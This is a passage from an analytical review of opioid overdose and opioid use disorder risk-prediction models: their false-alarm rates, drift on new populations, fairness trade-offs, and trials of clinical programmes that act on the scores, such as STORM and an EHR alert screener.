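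A rough calculation shows that the low sensitivity is about what one should expect from a model with a c-statistic of 0.815 and such a high threshold. Suppose that the scores, after suitable rescaling, follow bell curves of the same width among people who have an event and people who don't. A c-statistic of 0.815 then means that the centres of the two curves are about 1.27 standard deviations apart. To flag only 0.35% of the people without an event, the threshold has to be about 2.69 standard deviations above their average, which is about 1.4 above the average of the people with one. Only 7.7% of the people with an event would score above that threshold.

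Hooker and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated and underestimated risk for the patients who had an event. The underestimate is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives most people who have a rare event a low predicted risk. Most of them look like the many people who don't have one.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

In the Epic study, about 34 in every 10,000 patients had an event. Suppose a model much more sensitive than Epic's had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 primary care patients, it would correctly flag about 27 of the 34 who would have an event and wrongly flag about 997 of the other 9,966. Only about 27 of the 1,024 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 2.7%. The same sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 30% in the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients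 because the base rate there was 5%.

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

A flag multiplies a person's odds of having the event by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 here. If the odds start at 1 to 19 (a 5% base rate), they become 8 to 19. If they start at about 1 to 293, as they did in these clinics, they become 8 to 293, or roughly 1 to 37. An Epic flag multiplied the odds by 22, which is a strong signal by the standards of medical prediction, but that raised them to only about 1 to 13.

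For half of the flags to be correct at a sensitivity of 80%, the model could wrongly flag no more than 27 of the 9,966, which requires a specificity of 99.7%. None of the opioid models discussed here comes close to that combination. Published overdose models commonly produce many false alarms, largely because overdose is rare in the general population.

Scoring only people whose risk is already high, such as patients in hospital after an overdose, raises the base rate, and therefore the PPV, without improving the model. Counting events over a longer period has the same effect, so a PPV for three months is not directly comparable with a PPV for a year. But a tool that scores only high-risk people does nothing for everyone else, and in the Epic study almost all the events happened to people whose records looked unremarkable.

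### What moving the threshold trades

Epic could catch more cases by lowering its threshold. We can estimate how this would have affected the 704,764 patients by using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

| Threshold | Events caught (of 2,362) | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, as measured | 185 (8%) | 2,480 | 6.9% |
| Lower, to catch half (estimate) | 1,181 (50%) | about 72,000 | 1.6% |
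| Lower still, to catch most (estimate) | 1,890 (80%) | about 235,000 | 0.8% |

At the lowest of these thresholds, a third of all primary care patients would be "high risk", which no clinic could act on.

According to Filter, the tool's designers meant clinicians to expect one real case in every ten flags. Hooker told the magazine that this is too many false alarms for clinical practice and that the missed cases are particularly concerning. Both complaints are fair, but changing the threshold cannot fix both. Filter suggests that Epic could reduce its tolerance for false positives, but with the same underlying model this would require a higher threshold and lower the sensitivity below 7.8%. Only a model that ranks patients better, or one that uses information missing from the records, could reduce both kinds of error at once.

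British data on a rarer and more serious event give a measured version of the same trade. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues followed 1,026,139 patients without cancer who had just received a first opioid prescription, mostly codeine. Within two years, 1,226 of them, or 0.12%, had died with an opioid listed on the death certificate as the main cause or a contributing one. The researchers compared a regression model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results are averaged) and a neural network. For the regression model, they report two thresholds:

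| Patients flagged | Deaths caught | PPV | Patients flagged for each death caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.2% | 75.1% | 0.56% | 181 |
| 5% | 36.0% | 1.24% | 81 |

Here too the c-statistic was high, at 84%. Even at the stricter threshold, about 99 of every 100 flagged patients did not die of an opioid-related cause within two years. The researchers mention, as one possible use, choosing other treatments for patients whose risk is too high to prescribe opioids at all, but nearly all of those patients would lose a painkiller even though they would not have died of an opioid-related cause in that time.

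Some researchers try to put both errors on one scale with a measure called net benefit. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* uses it for a model that predicts a first OUD diagnosis in the next three months among patients who have started opioids. The data come from OneFlorida+, a research network of health systems in Florida and neighbouring states. In the validation group of 60,694 patients, the model flagged 6,696 people, roughly the top tenth, and 218 of them received a diagnosis. This is a PPV of 3.3% and a sensitivity of 67%, since there were 323 diagnoses in all. (The paper also gives an OUD rate of 9.51% for the top tenth, which does not fit these counts.)

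Net benefit is correct flags per patient minus weighted false alarms per patient. The weight is *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk at which a clinician would think it worth acting. The Florida team used 0.9%, the model's cutoff for the top tenth, which makes the weight about 1/110. Net benefit is therefore 218/60,694 − (6,478/60,694 × 1/110), or 0.0026. The paper describes this as 2.6 additional true cases found per 1,000 patients after accounting for false alarms, and as evidence of substantial clinical value.

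That conclusion depends on the assumption that finding one case is worth 110 false alarms. The model produced about 30 false alarms for each case it found. If a false alarm does more than a thirtieth as much harm as finding a case does good, the net benefit is negative and the clinic would do better to flag nobody. The harm is probably below that threshold when a false alarm leads to a phone call, but probably above it when a doctor stops a patient's pain treatment. The paper says that a low PPV may be acceptable for supportive measures and warns against using the score to refuse or abruptly stop prescriptions.

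### How models perform on other patients

Models usually perform worse in new places. The Florida model had a c-statistic of 0.879 on its own validation group. The team then applied it, without retraining, to 129,215 patients at UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system. These patients were older and much more often white. The c-statistic fell to 0.756, and the PPV in the top tenth from 3.3% to 2.5%.

The small drop in PPV came with a larger drop in the share of OUD cases the model caught. About 0.58% of the Pennsylvania patients received an OUD diagnosis in a three-month window. If the model flagged a tenth of them with a PPV of 2.5%, it caught about 43% of the cases, compared with 67% in Florida. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* nonetheless calls the external validation successful. The ranking was still useful, since patients with the top 1% of scores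 had 14 times the average rate of OUD. But a Pennsylvania clinic that relied on the Florida figures would have expected the model to miss a third of cases, when it would have missed more than half.

When a model is used on new patients, its estimates of their risk can deteriorate far more than its ability to rank them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested their models on a second set of 337,015 British patients, whose doctors used different records software. The c-statistics, which measure ranking, held up well at about 81% to 82%. But at six months after the first prescription, the regression model predicted 7.6 times as many opioid-related deaths as occurred, the random forest 3.8 times as many and the neural network 2.9 times. At two years the figures were 4.5, 2.8 and 2.2. The regression model overestimated risk the most even though it was slightly the best at ranking the new patients.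 A doctor who told one of these patients that their six-month risk of death was 0.5% might have been giving a figure several times too high.

Differences in record-keeping may explain part of this. In the first dataset, 22.6% of patients had a record of depression and 1.5% had a record of a substance use disorder. In the second, 7.8% and 0.5% did. The populations may have differed, but a gap this large within one country suggests that the two systems also recorded the conditions differently. If so, a model that uses these diagnoses will produce different scores in each system even if the patients are the same.

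Reps and colleagues ran this kind of test systematically, building an OUD model on each of four American insurance databases and trying each model on the other three. The models had c-statistics from 0.76 to 0.85 on their own databases and from 0.59 to 0.81 on the others. The lowest result came from a model built on older people with Medicare and tried on people with commercial insurance. Two models built on commercially insured patients reached 0.81 on people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which was slightly better than they did on their own databases. A c-statistic depends on how varied the patients are as well as on the model. If a population contains many people at obviously low risk and some at obviously high risk, any reasonable model will rank them well.

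Vendors' own accuracy figures tend to be optimistic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's other models. Epic had reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the independent studies averaged 0.65. For a model meant to identify patients who need end-of-life care, the company's figure was 0.89 and the independent average was 0.76. Results for the sepsis model also varied between hospitals, from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, so a good result at one hospital gives limited assurance about another. The review did not include the Opioid Risk Score, and such checks remain scarce for opioid models. Frimpong and Hlormenu found that researchers had externally validated few prediction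 models for any substance.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

All these figures depend on the medical record being correct. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* acknowledges that its diagnosis codes probably miss some people with OUD, because clinicians differ in how they diagnose it and may be reluctant to record it. A "false alarm" may therefore correctly identify someone whose OUD was never recorded.

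If the records contain only half of all events, for flagged and unflagged patients alike, the group flagged by Epic's score would contain 370 true cases instead of 185, and the PPV would be 13.9%. The sensitivity would stay at 7.8%, because the number of missed cases would also double. Under-recording could therefore explain a fair number of the apparent false alarms, but not the low sensitivity.

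Under-recording is probably uneven. People who frequently see doctors have more chances to be diagnosed and fuller records from which a model can calculate a high score. The number of outpatient visits was among the strongest predictors in the Florida model. Frequent visits may reflect pain, illness or an effort to obtain opioids, but the model may also have partly learned that more visits lead to more diagnoses. People who use street opioids and avoid clinics would have low scores and no diagnosis, and the evaluation would count those scores as correct.

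Another problem with Epic's model is that it combines OUD diagnoses and overdoses into a single outcome. Webster told Anson that this is a mistake, and pointed out that some patients overdose while taking their medicines exactly as prescribed. A clinician who sees a high score cannot tell which of the two is predicted, although they call for different responses. Combining them also excludes everyone who already has an OUD diagnosis, as Hooker pointed out to Filter. Many of the people in greatest danger of an overdose are in that group. Separate models would solve this, but each would predict a rarer event, so its PPV could be even lower.

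It is also odd to count a diagnosis as a bad event, because for someone who has had untreated OUD for years, it may be the start of effective treatment. Once clinicians can see the scores, the scores can change the outcomes. A flag may prompt a doctor to ask about opioid use and record a diagnosis that would otherwise have come later or never, which makes the model look more accurate. But if a flag leads to help that prevents an overdose, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

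Even a model that predicted diagnoses perfectly could mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, cite Kilby's argument that predictive models of opioid use are not aligned with the goal of improving patient care. For example, one patient might have an 8% chance of developing opioid use disorder without a prescription and a 9% chance with one, because most of the risk comes from a long history of other drug use. Another might have a 1% chance without it and a 4% chance with it. A risk model would rank the first patient higher, but withholding the prescription would reduce the second patient's risk three times as much. The first patient would go without pain relief for little protection. To advise on prescribing, a model would have to estimate how much the prescription changes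 each person's risk.

### Old data and a changed drug supply

Epic trained its model on data from 2015 to 2018, according to Filter, and Hooker and colleagues tested it on patients seen from 2021 onward. In between, illicit fentanyl had become more dominant and more people were using it with stimulants. Nicole Fitzgerald, an epidemiologist at Columbia University who studies drug trends, told the magazine that the model does not reflect these changes. Hooker and colleagues did not compare the old model with one trained on recent patients, so their 2026 test cannot show how much of the error comes from the age of the data.

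The veterans' health service has the same problem with its risk tool, STORM. Its developers built the model using data on patients from 2010 and 2011, and by 2023 had updated it only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, according to McElfresh and colleagues. Even a well-designed randomised trial of a programme built around the tool does not keep its predictions up to date.

Old data can cause two kinds of error. First, a predictor's link to risk may change. A high prescribed dose was a direct sign of danger when prescribed pills caused most overdoses, but where most deaths involve street fentanyl, a patient with no prescription may be at greater risk. Second, the base rate may change. Opioid-related deaths in the US fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. If overdoses in a clinic's population fell by the same proportion and nothing else changed, the model's c-statistic could stay the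 same while its predicted risks became too high and its PPV dropped by about a fifth.

Models that use written text also need updating as drug vocabulary changes. Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026), in *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders and overdose*, give the example of xylazine, a veterinary sedative that has spread through the illicit drug supply and causes severe skin wounds. People who use it may call it "tranq" or "anestesia de caballo" (horse anaesthetic), and a search for standard drug names would miss both. Zhu and colleagues recommend paying people who use drugs to help identify such terms.

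### Errors that fall unevenly on different groups

A model can have acceptable overall accuracy and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The American studies have focused most on race.

One of the most detailed checks concerns a neural network that detects opioid misuse from clinicians' notes on hospital patients. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier in hospitalized adult patients*, give its original sensitivity as 79% and its specificity as 91%. "Heroin" and "polysubstance abuse" were among the terms that most increased a patient's score. Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, compared the share of cases it missed among Black, Hispanic, white and other patients, using the 1,000 patients from its development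 and 53,974 from a second health system.

According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the classifier missed 32% of the Black patients who were misusing opioids, nearly twice the share it missed among white patients. The missed Black patients also had higher risks of hospitalisation and death. The misses were therefore not confined to mild cases, though this does not prove that a flag would have saved those patients.

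The wording of clinical notes may contribute to such differences. Zhu and colleagues point out that clinicians more often describe Black patients as "noncompliant" or "agitated", and that a model may learn to treat these words as signs of risk. But that would tend to produce false alarms among Black patients, the opposite of what the Thompson team found. Misses are more likely if clinicians ask some patients about opioids less often or write down less of what they say. Both problems can occur together, so checking only for misses or only for false alarms may overlook some of the harm.

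The Florida model also missed Black patients more often. When it flagged the top tenth of scores, the miss rate for Black patients was 1.23 times the rate for white patients, or roughly 38% against 31% based on the published counts. Only about 65 Black patients in the validation group had a recorded OUD diagnosis, so chance could produce a gap of this size at one threshold, although the gap appeared at most of the thresholds the researchers tried. In Pennsylvania, they found that error rates were similar across race but differed more clearly by age, with the model missing more cases among people over 65 than among those under 35.

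*Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* judged the racial gap acceptable because the ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, an Australian hospital study, applied the same convention, often called the 80% rule, to age, sex and Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander identification. A serious weakness of the rule is that the result can depend on whether one compares the rates of missed cases or caught cases. If the hospital classifier missed 32% of Black patients and about 17% of white patients, the ratio of miss rates is 1.9, far outside the accepted range. The same classifier caught 68% and about 83%, a ratio of 0.82, which is within the range.

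The evidence for other tools is thinner. The developers of STORM found that it predicts less well for veterans who are older, non-white or female, and McElfresh and colleagues reported in 2023 that work to reduce these gaps was under way. They found no public subgroup analysis of NarxCare, a commercial score based on prescription monitoring data that was reportedly used by 44 of the 54 US monitoring programs. The published tests of NarxCare covered limited groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, so nobody outside the company can tell how large its errors are in other places or among particular groups.

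### Correcting the gaps

Once researchers find a gap between groups, they can try to reduce it by giving under-represented patients more weight in training, penalising unequal error rates while fitting the model, or setting a different threshold for each group afterwards.

Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, took the third approach. They trained neural networks to recognise people with OUD in the 2020 US national household survey on drug use, then looked for thresholds that would make sensitivity and specificity more similar across groups defined by sex, race, income, marital status and work. Each set of thresholds gave a prediction for every person, and a weighted vote decided between them. By their measure, racial bias fell by 41.6% with one version of the network and by 1.5% with another that differed only in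 the procedure used to fit it.

Frimpong and Hlormenu rightly cite this work as evidence that bias can be measured and changed, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Only 41 of the 6,579 people in the test group had OUD. The better version identified 38 of them, so each person with OUD accounts for 2.4 percentage points of sensitivity. In a racial group with five cases, one changed prediction would move sensitivity by 20 points. The network's inputs also included past heroin use and drug treatment, which makes recognising OUD much easier than forecasting it. Even so, its published accuracy of 90.2% implies about 640 false alarms alongside the 38 correct flags, a PPV of less than 6%.

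Separate thresholds also require a health service to know each patient's race or ethnicity, which Zhu and colleagues note is often missing from records or recorded inconsistently. A patient may reasonably object to a rule that gives two people with the same score different labels because of their race, even if the purpose is to miss fewer people in a group for which the model works poorly.

### Why fairness measures conflict

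Better data would not settle every dispute about fairness, because some of the usual measures cannot all be equal at the same time. Researchers commonly ask for one or more of the following:

- equal sensitivity, so that people who will have the event are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group;
- equal false positive rates, so that people who will not have the event are equally likely to be wrongly flagged;
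- equal PPV, so that a flag means the same thing in each group;
- equal flagging rates, so that the same share of each group is flagged.

Suppose that 2% of group A and 1% of group B will have an overdose, and that a model has 50% sensitivity and 10% PPV in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Will overdose | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (sensitivity 50%) | 100 | 50 |
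| Flagged in total (PPV 10%) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 900 of 9,800 | 450 of 9,900 |
| False positive rate | 9.2% | 4.5% |

Someone in group A who will never overdose is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. Nobody has programmed the model to treat the groups differently. The gap follows from the definitions, since

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

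If sensitivity and PPV are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. Raising group B's false positive rate to 9.2% while keeping sensitivity at 50% would produce about 910 wrong flags alongside the 50 correct ones. The PPV in group B would then fall to 5.2%, so a flag there would be wrong more often. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false alarms. Group A also has twice as many flags, and equalizing the flagging rates would require sensitivity or PPV to differ between the groups.

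*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict treatment dropout, using 366,825 American outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019. About 60% of the episodes among Black patients ended early, compared with 53% among white patients, and the models overestimated the likelihood of dropping out for Black patients. Some difference in false positive rates is expected when one threshold is applied to groups with different dropout rates, but it can still do harm. A clinic might use the prediction to offer transport and more frequent appointments, or it might treat the patient as a poor prospect.

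The researchers tried all three types of correction. Each reduced some gaps but often increased errors for another group or lowered overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues focus on sensitivity and false positive rates because, in their setting, a missed patient loses the chance of early support and a wrongly flagged one may face unnecessary monitoring. The same reasoning suggests that unequal sensitivity is the greater concern when a flag brings an offer of free naloxone, since missed patients don't get the offer, while false positive rates and PPV matter more when a flagged patient could lose their pain medicine.

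Errors in the recorded outcome make even this choice less reliable, because all of these measures except the flagging rate depend on the records to identify who had the event. Suppose that group B's true rate of opioid use disorder is also 2%, but clinicians have diagnosed only half of the cases. In an audit based on diagnoses, a model that finds 50 of the 100 recorded cases appears to have the same 50% sensitivity as in group A. If it finds only ten of the 100 undiagnosed cases, it has found 60 of 200 in total, and its true sensitivity in group B is 30%.

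## Do patients fare better when a health service acts on the scores?

An accurate score helps a patient only if someone responds to it and the response works. Studies of several health services that act on risk scores, including a randomised trial of more than 44,000 people, found that scores can lead to more case reviews and more orders for naloxone and treatment. No completed study described here shows that acting on the scores reduces overdoses. The most encouraging result is a lower death rate among American veterans, but it comes from an outcome that the researchers added after the trial had started.

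### Case reviews for veterans with high scores

The US veterans' health service built STORM for patients with an opioid prescription, and McElfresh and colleagues note that the military health system uses it too. Chinman, Gellad and colleagues (2019), in *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, describe STORM's dashboard, which updates every night. It shows each patient's estimated chance of an overdose or suicide-related event, and a category from "low" to "very high". It also lists relevant diagnoses and prescriptions, safety measures already in place, and upcoming appointments.

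In March 2018, the health service ordered its medical centres to review every patient in the "very high" category. A team of clinicians from different specialties looks at the patient's risk, prescriptions and treatment, and may check the state's prescription database. The team then decides whether the patient needs anything more, such as naloxone or a referral to a pain specialist, and records the decision in the patient's file.

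At first, "very high" meant the top 1% of scores nationally, a predicted risk above 16.56%. The health service then widened the category to the top 5%, a predicted risk above 6.09%, and randomised when each medical centre made the change so that researchers could measure its effect. All 140 centres entered the trial in April 2018 with the 1% cutoff. One group switched in February 2019 and the rest in August. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every centre eventually switches, and those still waiting help to show what would have happened without the change.

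The trial covered 44,042 patients whose scores lay between the top 1% and the top 5%. In the treatment group, the centre's switch had moved patients into the "very high" category, so the centre had to review them. The trial excluded patients in the top 1%, whom centres had to review throughout, so it provides no evidence about the people with the highest scores.

The primary outcome covered nine kinds of serious adverse event within 127 days, including several types of overdose, suicide-related events, opioid detoxification, falls and other accidents.

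| | Control group | Treatment group | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | odds ratio 5.1 |
| Had any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | no significant difference |
| Died from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | odds ratio 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94) |

Serious adverse events did not change. The review may have had no effect on them, but the trial could also have missed a benefit. It counted only events that the veterans' health service had recorded, and patients who have a review may see the service's doctors more often, which would put more of their events on record. Falls alone affected 7.3% of patients, so the combined figure gives little information about overdoses. The trial could also reliably detect only a relative difference of about 15% or more.

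The recording problem does not affect the result for deaths, because the health service's data include deaths wherever they occur. An odds ratio of 0.78 means 22% lower odds of dying. At the control group's death rate, that is about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in four months, which would be a very large benefit for an administrative change.

There is reason to be cautious about the difference in deaths, because the researchers had not planned to analyse deaths when the trial began and they tested eleven outcomes in all (the nine events, the combined measure and deaths). The confidence interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so a gap this large would arise by chance about eight times in 1,000 if the mandate had no effect. A strict correction for eleven tests would require a p-value below 0.005.

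The benefit also appears only after statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher in the treatment group. A stepped-wedge trial needs some adjustment because treatment periods come later than control periods. In this trial, the researchers also stopped following control patients when their centre switched to treatment, which left some of them less time in which a death would count. Analyses with different inclusion rules gave similar results, but the estimate still depends on the statistical model having separated the effect of the mandate from everything else that changed between 2018 and 2020.

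It is also hard to see how the reviews could have prevented so many deaths. The treatment group had about 26 more reviews per 100 patients than the control group. If the reviews alone explain the result, those 26 reviews prevented about 1.4 deaths, or one for every 18 reviews. But only about one in 15 control patients died. Unless the teams mainly chose patients who were especially likely to die, the extra reviews would have had to prevent roughly four in five of the deaths among the people reviewed.

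The researchers suggest that the mandate may also have worked because a "very high" label changed how often patients used the health service or how doctors prescribed opioids. On average, treated patients received half a safety measure more than controls, from a list that included naloxone, drug screening and a suicide safety plan. Changes in prescribing could also do harm. Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) point out that stopping opioids may endanger high-risk patients who have taken them for a long time.

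A companion study, *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022), tested whether warning medical centres of consequences would lead to more reviews. Half of the centres, chosen at random, received a version of the 2018 order warning that any centre that completed fewer than 97% of its required reviews within six months would have to accept outside coaching, write an action plan and undergo extra oversight. The study found no difference in serious adverse events or deaths between the two groups. Unexpectedly, patients were significantly more likely to have a review at the centres that had received no warning.

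The companion study found no sign that centres with more reviews had fewer deaths, as would be expected if reviews save many lives. However, a small difference in reviews would be unlikely to produce a visible difference in deaths. A shortage of staff time may explain the low review rates better than a lack of motivation. According to the trial report, the move from 1% to 5% strained clinicians at many centres, and some centres streamlined their reviews in response. If centres still waiting to switch copied these methods and began reviewing more patients early, the trial would have underestimated the mandate's effect.

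### A hospital screener that reads clinical notes

The University of Wisconsin's hospital used a model to detect patients who might already have opioid use disorder (OUD) and to recommend that an addiction specialist see them. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model, and the study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

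The screener converts the free text of each clinical note into standard codes for medical concepts, so that different wordings of the same diagnosis get the same code. A neural network then turns the codes into a probability score. Its developers trained it on more than 35,000 hospital stays in which patients had also answered a drug-use questionnaire. The screener recalculates the score whenever someone adds a note. If the score is above 0.05, an alert appears when a clinician opens the patient's chart. The alert recommends a consultation with the addiction team and preselects an assessment of withdrawal symptoms.

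Afshar and colleagues give the example of a man who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. A nurse's note about his symptoms was followed by a list of past conditions, including asthma, two fractures and a heroin overdose. The model gave him a score of 0.68.

The hospital used the alerts on all adult wards from March to October 2023, and the researchers compared that period with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The study covered 51,760 stays, about a third of them with the screener running.

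| | Before the screener | With the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who had an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% |
| Adults who received medication for OUD | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Typical (median) time to a consultation order | 8.4 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Readmitted within 30 days, among those who had a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, among all adults | 13.9% | 14.0% |

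The main test was whether the consultation rate would fall by no more than 0.5 percentage points. It passed, but the test was easy because the researchers had chosen that margin when they expected about 3% of patients to have OUD. The starting consultation rate was only 1.35%, so it could have fallen by more than a third and stayed within the margin. The rate rose slightly, but the rise was compatible with chance.

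UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes the AI method as just as effective as relying on clinicians alone. But clinicians could still order consultations themselves in 2023, and most consultations began that way. The study is therefore not evidence that a hospital could replace clinicians' own referrals with the screener.

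Other sources mostly quote the readmission result. Among patients who had a consultation, the odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower in the screener period (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91). The numbers are small, with 63 readmissions among 460 patients before the screener was introduced and 21 among 267 afterwards.

The alert can directly explain only a little of this difference. Only 34 of the 267 consultations came through it, and at the earlier readmission rate, about five of those 34 patients would have returned within 30 days. Afshar and colleagues estimate that there were 15.6 fewer readmissions than expected, so even if the alert had prevented all five, about eleven would remain unexplained. Some clinicians may have seen an alert, dismissed it and ordered a consultation later by the usual route. Afshar and colleagues also suggest that repeated alerts reminded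 clinicians of patients' needs.

Chance and differences between the patients are at least as plausible. Alcohol misuse, for example, was less common among those who had a consultation in 2023 (22.5%, against 32.0% before). The researchers adjusted for an overall illness score, but a before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes between the two periods. Frimpong and Hlormenu rightly call the result an association rather than a demonstrated effect.

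The university's article goes further than the study by reporting the lower odds for patients whom the AI identified, although the study compared everyone who had a consultation in each period. The article also reports about $108,800 in health care savings. That figure appears to be the $6,801 the hospital spent per avoided readmission multiplied by 16 avoided readmissions, which is a cost, not a saving. The study puts the average cost of a readmission at $16,300, so avoiding 16 would save about $261,000. But the hospital spent about $106,000 on running the screener and related care over the eight months, after spending $355,700 to build and introduce it. The screener produced a saving only if it caused the drop in readmissions.

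The alerts were also burdensome. The system issued 4,328 alerts for 157 hospital stays, with a median of ten per stay, and clinicians dismissed most of them, usually without giving a reason. A survey during early testing was too small to predict how a whole hospital would respond. All six clinicians who answered it had said the alert was helpful and did not disrupt their work.

### Relapse warnings for people with alcohol problems

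Previct Alcohol, the Swedish platform with a relapse predictor, combines a portable breathalyser, a smartphone app for the patient and a website for the caregiver. The review *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)* identifies three alcohol tools that send risk indicators to care providers and lists only Previct as having reported clinical outcomes.

The predictor estimates the risk of relapse in the next one to three days, using breath tests, questionnaires, reported cravings and completed tasks from the past one to seven weeks. When the risk is high, the patient and the caregiver receive a warning, and the platform can automatically message the patient. Relapse here means two or more consecutive days on which the platform's own measure of sobriety drops sharply.

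In *Evaluation of 6 years of eHealth data in the alcohol use disorder field*, Wallden, Dahlberg and colleagues (2024) compared data from before and after the launch of Previct's relapse predictor in May 2021. They ran the predictor on the older data to find out when it would have issued warnings, then compared relapses after those hypothetical warnings with relapses after real ones. The risk of a short relapse was 9% lower after real warnings, and the risk of one lasting more than three days was 18% lower. Some of the team work for Kontigo Care, which makes Previct.

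There was no control group, the launch overlapped with the pandemic, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for the reductions. The comparison with older data is also biased if that data included the predictor's training data, on which the predictor would probably be more accurate. More relapses would then follow the hypothetical warnings in the older data than the real warnings, even if the real ones had no effect.

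Relapse did not become less common overall. Patients spent 22% of their days in relapse in 2020 and 25% in 2022, the first full year with the predictor. The predictor could still have helped, because it warned of only about one relapse in six. Reducing that sixth by 9% to 18% would lower the total by only 1.5% to 3%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The platform recorded 4,679 relapses in 2021. That year, 384 confirmed relapses followed a warning, and Wallden and colleagues estimate that there would have been 420 to 460 without the predictor.

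About two in three warnings were not followed by a measurable relapse. Wallden and colleagues argue that even a wrong warning can help by reminding a caregiver to get in touch. This is plausible, but it would mean that some of the benefit comes from the contact and does not depend on accurate prediction. A programme could test this by sending caregivers the same number of reminders on random days.

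### Decision support in primary care

Primary care doctors write many opioid prescriptions and see patients who never visit an addiction specialist. Several teams have therefore added risk scores to clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient.

One large randomised trial of this kind has reported results. *Pragmatic Clinical Trial to Improve Screening and Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* (Rossom, 2023) describes the tool, which alerts clinicians and patients to an elevated risk of opioid use disorder (OUD). It then guides the clinician through screening, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, including how to start buprenorphine. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) reports that clinics were randomly assigned to receive the tool or continue as usual. The trial ran in 92 clinics from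 April 2021 to December 2023, according to *Clinical decision tool increased OUD treatment orders in primary care* (I.M. Matters, 2025). Its 10,891 patients had an OUD diagnosis in the past two years, an opioid overdose in the past six months, or a high risk score.

The tool did not change the primary outcome, which was the share of high-risk patients who received an OUD diagnosis within 30 days. Clinicians who had the tool ordered more naloxone and more treatment. But CTN Library, which lists studies from a US network of addiction trials, reports no difference in how many days patients had medication for OUD over the next 90 days. Overdose and death rates did not differ either. Perhaps the extra orders did not lead to more time on treatment because some patients never started or soon stopped.

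Two newer studies focus on overdose and use machine-learning models from overlapping research teams. Both flag patients whose scores would have put them in the top 7.5% of the people whose data trained the model, and both exclude patients who have cancer or are in hospice care.

The DEMONSTRATE pilot trial began in April 2025 in 13 University of Florida clinics. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that interrupts doctors when they sign an opioid order for a flagged patient. If the patient has had no naloxone order in the past year, the alert has one ready, and the doctor has to opt out to avoid placing it. The alert also recommends discussing the risks with the patient and improving their pain treatment and mental health care. If there is already a naloxone order, the alert prompts the doctor to confirm that the patient has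 the medicine. The alert stops for a year if the doctor orders naloxone and for six months if the patient declines it.

DEMONSTRATE has no control group, because the clinics' leaders wanted everyone to start together. Its main outcome is also very easy to achieve. A patient counts as a success if they meet any of six conditions after six months, including having naloxone, having had no overdose, or taking less than a specified opioid dose. Hong and colleagues expect only about one in 333 flagged patients to overdose within three months, so almost every patient would meet the "no overdose" condition without an alert. The separate results for each condition will be more informative, especially the share of patients who have naloxone. The team has not yet published results.

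The mPROVEN trial has a much stronger design. Gellad and colleagues divided 181 primary care practices in the UPMC health system at random into three groups. The first gives usual care. In the second, a flag in the sidebar of the patient's record tells the clinician that the patient has an elevated overdose risk. The third group has the flag plus prompts that require a response:

- When a clinician enters any prescription for a flagged patient who has no naloxone, a prompt offers to add it, with "order" as the default.
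- When a clinician starts an opioid, exceeds a daily dose equivalent to 50 milligrams of morphine, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a prompt asks for a short written reason.

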